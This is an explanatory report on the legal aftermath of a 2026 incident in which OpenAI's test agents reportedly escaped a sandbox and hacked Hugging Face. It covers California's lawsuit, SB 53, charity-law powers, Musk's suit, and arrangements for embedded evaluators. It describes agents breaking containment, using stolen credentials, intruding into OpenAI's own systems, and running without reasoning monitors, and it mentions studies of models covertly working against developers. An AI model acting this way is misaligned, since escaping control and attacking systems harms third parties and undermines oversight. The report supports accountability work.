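In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox meant to isolate them from outside systems. AI agents running on these models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days and allegedly involved about 700 agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and later published a technical report and commissioned an independent investigation.

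California Attorney General Bonta filed his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the July one. The state points to an agent that entered an Australian government health-statistics portal in June.

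The suit has two causes of action. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems. The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with the rights of a community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. The state argues that the possible harm to everyone who uses the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

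In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible under nuisance law for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. That paint was already on the walls, but much of the harm that the state wants to prevent in the OpenAI case has not happened yet, so the court will have to decide how large a risk must be before it counts as a nuisance.

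According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls.

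If the court counted 80 losses of control, each as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. Counting misleading statements instead could produce a much larger figure. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, and the total was so large because the company had sent out so many misleading communications.

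OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July and would continue to work with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations that OpenAI broke the law and created a nuisance.

### Why the state turned to older laws

The state brings two causes of action, and the front page of its complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision of the Civil Code, not SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 as an example of an "unlawful" practice in its unfair-competition claim, but the complaint's opening allegations concern unsafe testing and misleading assurances. The text of SB 53 suggests it would have been a poor basis for the whole case.

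SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but defines them narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and did so in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the July break-in fell outside the Act's disclosure and enforcement rules.

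To enforce the duty to follow a published framework, California would have to identify a specific promise that OpenAI broke. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for "Critical" models, so a "High" model could escape from a test without OpenAI clearly breaching that rule.

SB 53 provides for a fine when a developer violates its safety framework, while the Unfair Competition Law also allows a judge to order changes to a company's conduct. SB 53 leaves existing remedies intact, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that the newer Act had replaced them. Bonta also has powers over the OpenAI Foundation under charity law, but neither claim depends on those powers.

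A month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would apply whatever a developer had written in its framework.

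### When a safety statement becomes deceptive

Deception law does not require a contract. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on it, lost money or gave the company anything in return.

The law can also cover statements outside ordinary advertising. In the 1990s Nike responded to criticism of conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued on behalf of the public, alleging that these statements were false. The Supreme Court of California ruled in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) that they could be commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political debate, and let the case continue. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Nike had misled anyone. A developer's public account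 of how it tests its models is similar, since customers as well as critics may read it.

Specific statements are easier to prove false than vague ones. In *Consumer Advocates v. EchoStar* (2003), a California appeals court treated a satellite company's boast of "crystal clear" pictures as sales talk, but held that its claims to offer 50 channels and a seven-day programme guide were factual and could support a lawsuit. An AI developer's statement that "we take safety seriously" resembles the boast about picture quality, while "staff monitor every test" is a factual claim like the number of channels.

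Statements about current practice are easier to challenge than promises about the future, because a developer may have made a promise honestly and later changed its mind. A developer that describes monitoring it does not carry out misleads people from the start. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI assured the public that its tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. He will have to show what OpenAI told the public and that its practice differed enough to make those statements misleading.

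Deception law does not stop a developer from weakening a policy and openly announcing the change, but a court order could. If the state wins an injunction requiring OpenAI to monitor its tests, OpenAI would have to persuade a court to change or lift the order before it could drop the monitoring, even if it published a new framework.

Other states have similar laws. The Florida Attorney General's Office has sued OpenAI and Altman for, among other things, falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

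### When private outsiders can sue

Kasky did not claim that Nike had harmed him personally, and at the time he did not need to. California's voters changed the rule in 2004 by passing Proposition 64. A private person can now sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have been injured and have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. If they allege deception, they normally also have to show that they relied on the misleading statement. A customer who paid for ChatGPT because of a specific promise about secure testing might qualify, but a researcher who only read the promise would not.

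Private claimants can ask for an injunction and their money back, but not damages or civil penalties. They often add such a claim to a larger case, as in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), where an individual also sues for negligence and product liability.

An organisation can sometimes sue over a practice because it has spent staff time responding to it. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had diverted staff to deal with an insurer's policy. The Supreme Court of California accepted that this could count as lost money or property if the association had acted to further its existing mission and not to prepare the lawsuit. An evaluator that spent weeks correcting a developer's misleading safety claim might be able to use the same argument.

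Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX days before the state filed its own case (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They argue that the companies are building systems that the companies neither understand nor reliably control, and they ask for an injunction but no money. To get the injunction, the groups will have to show that the companies' conduct caused them to lose money or property, as Proposition 64 requires.

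Private claimants may also be able to enforce SB 53 indirectly. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the Supreme Court of California let customers base an unfair-competition claim on a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed the statute's private right to sue. By analogy, someone who lost money because a developer broke its framework could argue that the breach was an unlawful business practice. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's own penalties, but the law does not expressly rule out such a claim. A developer would probably respond that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the state.

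Public nuisance is harder for private claimants to use. California law lets a private person sue only if the nuisance has injured them in a special way. Hugging Face could plausibly meet that test, but an internet user worried about the next attack could not.

### Subpoenas and ordinary requests

Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An investigative subpoena is a legal demand for information that the state can make before it sues. If the company refuses, the state can ask a judge to order it to comply, and disobeying that order may be contempt of court.

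Even this power does not guarantee a full answer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI sent his office public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times. The lawsuit now lets the state use discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting" of events. A settlement before trial might keep much of that accounting from the public.

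The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation since the break-in, Myrow reports. The Commission can demand documents, written answers and testimony from companies it suspects of breaking the law. It can also order companies to file special reports without accusing them of anything. If a company refuses either kind of order, the Commission has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The Commission must generally keep trade secrets confidential. Its public findings can also take years. It ordered nine social media and video companies to provide information in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

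A researcher can send OpenAI the same questions Bonta did, but OpenAI has no duty to reply. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to give people a way to contact it, but not to answer them. The researcher also can't use California's public-records law to get incident reports, employees' reports or developers' assessments of the risks from using models internally, because all three are exempt. Members of the public may report an incident themselves, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only the reports that developers send. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymized annual summary.

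### Do enforceable frameworks become vaguer?

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. The state can fine a developer for training past a threshold at which its framework committed it to stop, but a commitment to "consider appropriate measures" contains almost nothing the developer could violate. SB 53 limits this tactic by requiring developers to address all ten topics, though a developer can address a topic without promising much about it.

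The best evidence for this objection is the thin document Anthropic published to comply with SB 53. But vague wording was already common in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is weaker evidence. It came nearly two months after SB 53 took effect, but Anthropic blamed the lack of similar commitments from its rivals, and some later amendments made the policy stricter. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework by August, but according to Constantin this was in response to the break-in, so even a much vaguer text would not prove that SB 53 was responsible.

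Deception law creates a similar incentive, since vague statements are hard to prove false. But it also makes keeping a cautious document for SB 53 and a more ambitious one for the public riskier. SB 53's duty to comply applies to the framework, while the Unfair Competition Law can also apply to the voluntary policy, blog posts and interviews if they mislead people about what the company does.

Legislators can reduce the problem by requiring some conduct directly, as OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would. A developer could not escape such a duty by writing a vaguer framework. But a fixed rule can go out of date, as parts of Anthropic's first policy did within a few years. New York may be able to update its requirements more quickly through its Department of Financial Services, but the department will need enough technical knowledge to judge how much monitoring is adequate.

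## OpenAI's restructuring and who may enforce its founding mission

OpenAI began as a charity, so state officials have powers over it that do not depend on its published frameworks or statements to consumers. Its founders set up a Delaware non-profit in December 2015 to develop AI for the public's benefit, and that non-profit still controls the company that makes ChatGPT. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their powers over charities to obtain safety commitments from OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to enforce the founding purpose himself but lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

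### Why the public usually cannot sue a charity

A charity's founding document states its purpose. Its directors break the law if they use its assets for anything else, even if they all agree to do so.

The beneficiaries of a family trust can sue a trustee who misuses the money. A charity's beneficiaries usually can't sue, because they are too numerous and too loosely defined. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". If any beneficiary could sue, a charity might spend its donations on lawyers. The law therefore makes the state's attorney general their representative, so in Hohfeld's terms the state has the claim and the public merely benefits from it.

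Courts have made exceptions for a few people close to a charity. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of the trustees objected to a plan to turn an osteopathic college into a conventional medical school. The Supreme Court of California let them sue, partly because relying on the Attorney General alone was impractical. It saw little risk of harassment from trustees, who are few and have a duty to manage the charity. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court similarly let a donor sue after it had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and claimed that the university had ignored the gift's conditions.

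Everyone else has to ask the Attorney General to act, or to let them sue in the state's name. Non-profits that opposed OpenAI's plans petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta in 2025. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to him that many of the non-profits' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The petitioners had no right to a ruling on who was correct.

### From a charity's subsidiary to a public benefit corporation

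In 2019 OpenAI, a non-profit, created a for-profit subsidiary under its control and capped investors' returns. It moved its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace the subsidiary with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public benefit. The new company would run the business, and the non-profit would support health care, education and science.

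Under that plan, the attorneys general would also have lost most of their oversight of the business, because they supervise charities and had authority over the company only through the non-profit. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the conversion, makes this point in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

After both attorneys general intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control. The conversion, completed on 28 October 2025, removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued that stake at $130 billion. The foundation also holds "Class N" shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Both the foundation and shareholders can remove directors, but shareholders need a two-thirds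 vote and can dismiss at most a third of the board in any twelve months.

The boards of the foundation and the business have almost the same members, which weakens the foundation's control. Robert Weissman, a critic of the deal, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory" because the non-profit had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

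Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced a "Statement of No Objection" the next day, after obtaining nearly the same commitments. The most important ones concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board:

- The committee oversees how OpenAI and the companies it controls handle safety and security when they develop and deploy models.
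- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

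The company's charter must also require its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. On other matters they may weigh profit against the mission.

Some of the other promises are weaker. The company agreed to publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles in which OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain notes that this commitment would be legally binding on the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

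The foundation must give Attorney General Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, the loss of its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete. Advance notice is much more useful to a regulator than the notice SB 53 requires, which can come up to 30 days after a change. However, Bonta cannot veto a change, so if he objects, he has to persuade a court to stop it.

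The six questions have these answers for the California agreement:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who holds the right? | The Attorney General, on behalf of the people of California. |
| What does OpenAI owe? | Some duties are precise, such as the 21 days' notice. Others are vague, such as continuing to "undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens". |
| Can OpenAI change or end it? | OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the Attorney General's written consent, but the foundation can change some of the arrangements it protects. |
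| Who can sue, and where? | The Attorney General and the foundation are the only parties. They take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. |
| What remedy follows? | The agreement sets no fines. The Attorney General could seek an order to comply, and keeps his powers under charity law. |
| Can the holder afford to use it? | Yes. The state has its own lawyers, and the foundation pays the reasonable cost of reviewing the changes that need 21 days' notice. |

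The agreement gives the state an immunity against OpenAI cancelling it, but its main weakness is that it offers much less protection against the foundation's directors reducing what it covers. The foundation keeps control only "so long as" it holds its Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up. The foundation can also change the safety committee's powers if it tells the Attorney General in advance, and the agreement sets no minimum notice period for such changes. The directors still owe a duty to the mission, and the Attorney General could sue them for breaching it.

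An outside safety group probably could not enforce the agreement as a third-party beneficiary, because the agreement's terms apply only to the parties. The group would also face the same obstacle as the residents in *Martinez*.

### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

Musk donated about $38 million to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020. He left its board in 2018, founded a rival, xAI, in 2023, and sued in federal court in August 2024. He argued that he had given the money on condition that OpenAI stay non-profit and open source, and that chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and OpenAI had broken those terms. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust can arise when a donor gives property intending the recipient to hold it for a specific charitable purpose.

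In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. Local News Matters reports that she called it a "toss-up" whether a trust existed, but agreed that using the public's money to turn a non-profit into a for-profit causes serious and irreparable harm.

OpenAI then asked the judge to reject the claims without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce (OpenAI, 2025). The judge disagreed in her January *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She relied on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, which says that the settlor, the person who creates a charitable trust, is among those who may enforce it. She also found that Musk had a special interest in this trust because he had kept a right to advise on his gifts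 and had some evidence that he attached conditions to them.

Musk had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, whose managers legally own the money and pass it on at the donor's suggestion. OpenAI said this ended his legal connection to the gifts. The judge answered that such a rule would reduce enforcement of many charitable trusts.

The judge did not decide whether Musk had created a trust. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one, but a gift to a hospital for medical research does, even though research is part of the hospital's ordinary work. The parties disputed whether Musk had set conditions, which was a factual question for the trial.

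When the trial began in spring 2026, only two claims remained for the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury was advisory, so the judge would make the final decision (Fortune, 2026). On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that both claims had been filed too late. The time limits were three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

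The trust claim therefore depended on whether Musk knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to the public launch of its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which Altman had described to Musk in advance. According to the Daily Journal, Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until a 2023 investment removed the profit caps. The jurors found the claims late, so they did not have to consider whether OpenAI had broken a trust. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk had sought $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

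Musk said he would appeal, but he could not immediately do so in the ordinary way because his antitrust claims in the same case were still pending. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the court file covering the case into August, reports that the judge had not granted the request and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still described the appeal as something Musk had said he would bring.

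### What a donor can take from the case

The January order supports donors who want to enforce a charity's mission, but it is one federal trial judge's reading of California law. It does not bind California courts, and an appeals court could disagree. It also helps only donors who can show that they gave for a specific purpose. Someone who donates through a charity's website without setting conditions can rarely show this. A donor who wants the power to sue should put the conditions in writing and have the charity sign them.

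The verdict shows that such a case is hard to time. OpenAI changed over several years, through a subsidiary, investments and finally a new corporate structure. A donor who sues after the first step may be unable to prove a breach, but may miss the deadline by waiting for clearer evidence. California gives its Attorney General ten years to bring actions over charitable assets, so the state can wait longer than Musk could.

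No court has decided whether OpenAI abandoned its founding mission, or whether a judge could reverse the restructuring if it had. Bonta's agreement leaves other litigation unaffected, so it does not settle those questions for anyone else.

### Shareholders and the 2% threshold

Delaware law separately requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. But under the statute, directors owe no duty to a member of the public merely because that person has an interest in the benefit.

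Under Section 367 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, only shareholders who hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares can sue over a failure to balance these interests. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2% of the total.

The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of the verdict, so a 2% stake would have cost about $17 billion. The foundation and the largest investors could meet that threshold, but a group of concerned employees or a small fund probably could not. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, which would reduce the threshold to $2 million. Anthropic, also a Delaware public benefit corporation, is already listed, so the lower figure should apply to it.

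A shareholder who meets the threshold still has a difficult case. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if they are informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement would approve their decision. Most investors bought their shares to make money, so they may not want to pay for a lawsuit that could delay a profitable product.

OpenAI's rule on safety may be easier to enforce because it forbids directors from considering profit. A small shareholder could argue that section 367 restricts only suits about balancing, not suits over breaches of this rule. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

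### The safety committee and the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 was the first major public test of the new structure. In September, lawyers and campaigners from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI published an assessment for Not For Private Gain (2026). They could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions that preceded the break-in.

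Some of those decisions were the kind the committee exists to oversee. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. OpenAI was not running its monitors for reading models' written reasoning on the evaluations involved.

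The assessment credits the committee with using its powers. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that it had twice made a formal request to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. This is some evidence against Weissman's view that the foundation's control is illusory, though OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or why.

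The campaigners doubted that a committee of part-time directors could supervise a company of OpenAI's size without its own staff, and they found no public evidence that the committee had any. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". OpenAI had promised that by late October it would name a second director to serve only on the foundation's board. As of September, it had not done so.

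Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments. It rated five as kept and eight as presumably kept, in most cases because it had no public evidence of a breach. It rated three as potentially broken: the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to give the foundation enough resources, and the promise that most directors would be independent. The other four were partly kept, uncertain or not yet due. The campaign had opposed the conversion. It had no records of what the directors considered, so it inferred the potential breach of the safety duty from the incident.

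OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the assessment. It had already said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the break-in. On 18 August it announced new safeguards, a revision of its Preparedness Framework and steps to slow model training, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. The campaign's main question was what the committee knew before the attack, and OpenAI's statements cover only what the company did afterwards.

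Bonta and Jennings are in a better position to find out. Under the California agreement, senior company officials must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and foundation board members must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give his office timely information about its operations. The agreement leaves Bonta free to bring a charity-law case in addition to his November lawsuit. It does not require him to publish what he learns at the meetings.

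## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

California's agreement with OpenAI entitles the Attorney General to regular meetings with the company's senior officials. Private evaluators have no comparable right and can work inside a developer only with its permission. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems. An evaluator with a contract can enforce the contract's terms, but neither company appears to have published any clause on when it may end the access.

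### Brief tests on the developer's terms

Before 2026, evaluators mostly tested models in the days or weeks before release, under contracts that gave the developer some control over what they published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from such contracts. OpenAI gave some testers early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the models' written reasoning. Testers could use their results in research, but needed OpenAI's written approval for any publication. They also had to keep the terms of the agreement confidential, so they needed permission even to tell readers what limits they had worked under.

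Another excerpt let researchers publish results from publicly available models without approval, and ended most confidentiality duties after two years. However, pre-release tests are run on models that are not yet public, and their results matter most before release. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and others. It also offered to pay all its assessors regardless of their findings, though some declined payment. Still, the right to approve reports can influence what evaluators write even if the company never refuses one, because they know it could.

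METR obtained better terms in early 2026 for a study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies could withhold non-public information about themselves but had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

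The companies still had considerable control. METR mentioned their redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company had approved non-public information for the report, it could leave the study without public notice, so a fifth company could have joined and left without readers knowing.

METR said it had offered these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This dependence affected the design of the study and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. METR also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

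### How two days at OpenAI became six

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in outside researchers to examine how its agents had behaved. METR sent two employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

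Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how their access grew. By early August they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work. On 3 August they asked for broader data to check whether they had seen everything relevant, but offered to continue without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer because collecting the full data would have taken much longer. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had assembled the data they already had.

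In their next draft, on 7 August, the evaluators warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated their check on a larger sample, estimated the share at about 30%, and invited them back again. On 15 and 16 August, it gave them about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which they already had, and enough information to confirm that the set was nearly complete.

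The investigators apparently had no right to those extra transcripts. Their main leverage was probably the warning in their draft, since a report that admitted to missing most of the evidence would have done little to reassure readers. OpenAI had agreed at the start that they could publicly describe the general scope and terms of their work. It may also have wanted an accurate account for its own purposes. Wijk and colleagues praise its staff for answering questions during an unusually busy period.

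OpenAI kept control of what the evaluators could investigate. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs.

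OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the description of scope and terms. It allowed only thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report had contained more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI sent its last redactions on 24 August, and the report came out two days later, at the same time as OpenAI's own account, which the investigators had not seen. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the text says otherwise, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgement on that.

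The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also admit they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their drafting and redactions. They stand by their main findings. An evaluator with a legal right to investigate the next incident would have had less reason to worry.

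### The September promises and the dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported. Anthropic had also pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same on 12 September, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

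Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for broad access, independent control over findings, and protection from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The letter has no legal force. Evaluators can refuse work on worse terms, but the developer can then approach another evaluator.

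Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators less in private negotiations than they had promised publicly. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

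OpenAI's answer does not specify how much it can redact. If a contract defines confidential information broadly enough, the power to redact it can give a developer nearly as much control as the power to approve the report. The definition in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts covered the outputs of unreleased models and even the tester's own work. OpenAI does not appear to have published the definition used in its newer contracts.

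Evaluators had little basis for suing over the September promises. Amodei and Altman spoke to the public and did not offer specific dates to a named evaluator, so their statements resemble a general policy more than the kind of promise at issue in *Barnes*. An evaluator that had hired staff because of those statements could try a promissory estoppel claim, but would have to show what "employee-level access" included and how long it was supposed to last. If the evaluator later signed a contract with narrower terms, a court would normally apply the contract.

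### Anthropic's three tiers

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Reuters describes three tiers:

| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | A narrow investigation, at present of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic must approve it. |
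| Second | None named in the announcement | More information than the first tier | The evaluator needs no approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may criticise publicly. |
| Third | METR | Access similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier. |

Six METR employees have computers from Anthropic, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

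METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text.

METR had already done this in a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions and attributed four of them to intellectual property. METR (2026) told readers that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and suggested a more accurate label for the fifth redaction. It also told readers that it thought disclosing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about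 one of them.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Bank examiners are there under legislation, and a bank cannot lawfully remove them for reaching conclusions it dislikes.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic funds this work directly. It has also run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, as Tom's Guide points out, so the arrangement seems to conflict with the open letter's condition on commercial ties. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in September, it said the details of evaluators' access and reporting were still unsettled. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence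 and transparency were critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It said they would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with staff. The terms differ considerably:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will publish two reports.
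- METR is studying misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on a further agreement about its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027.
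- Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the internals of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, though it will publish some of them.

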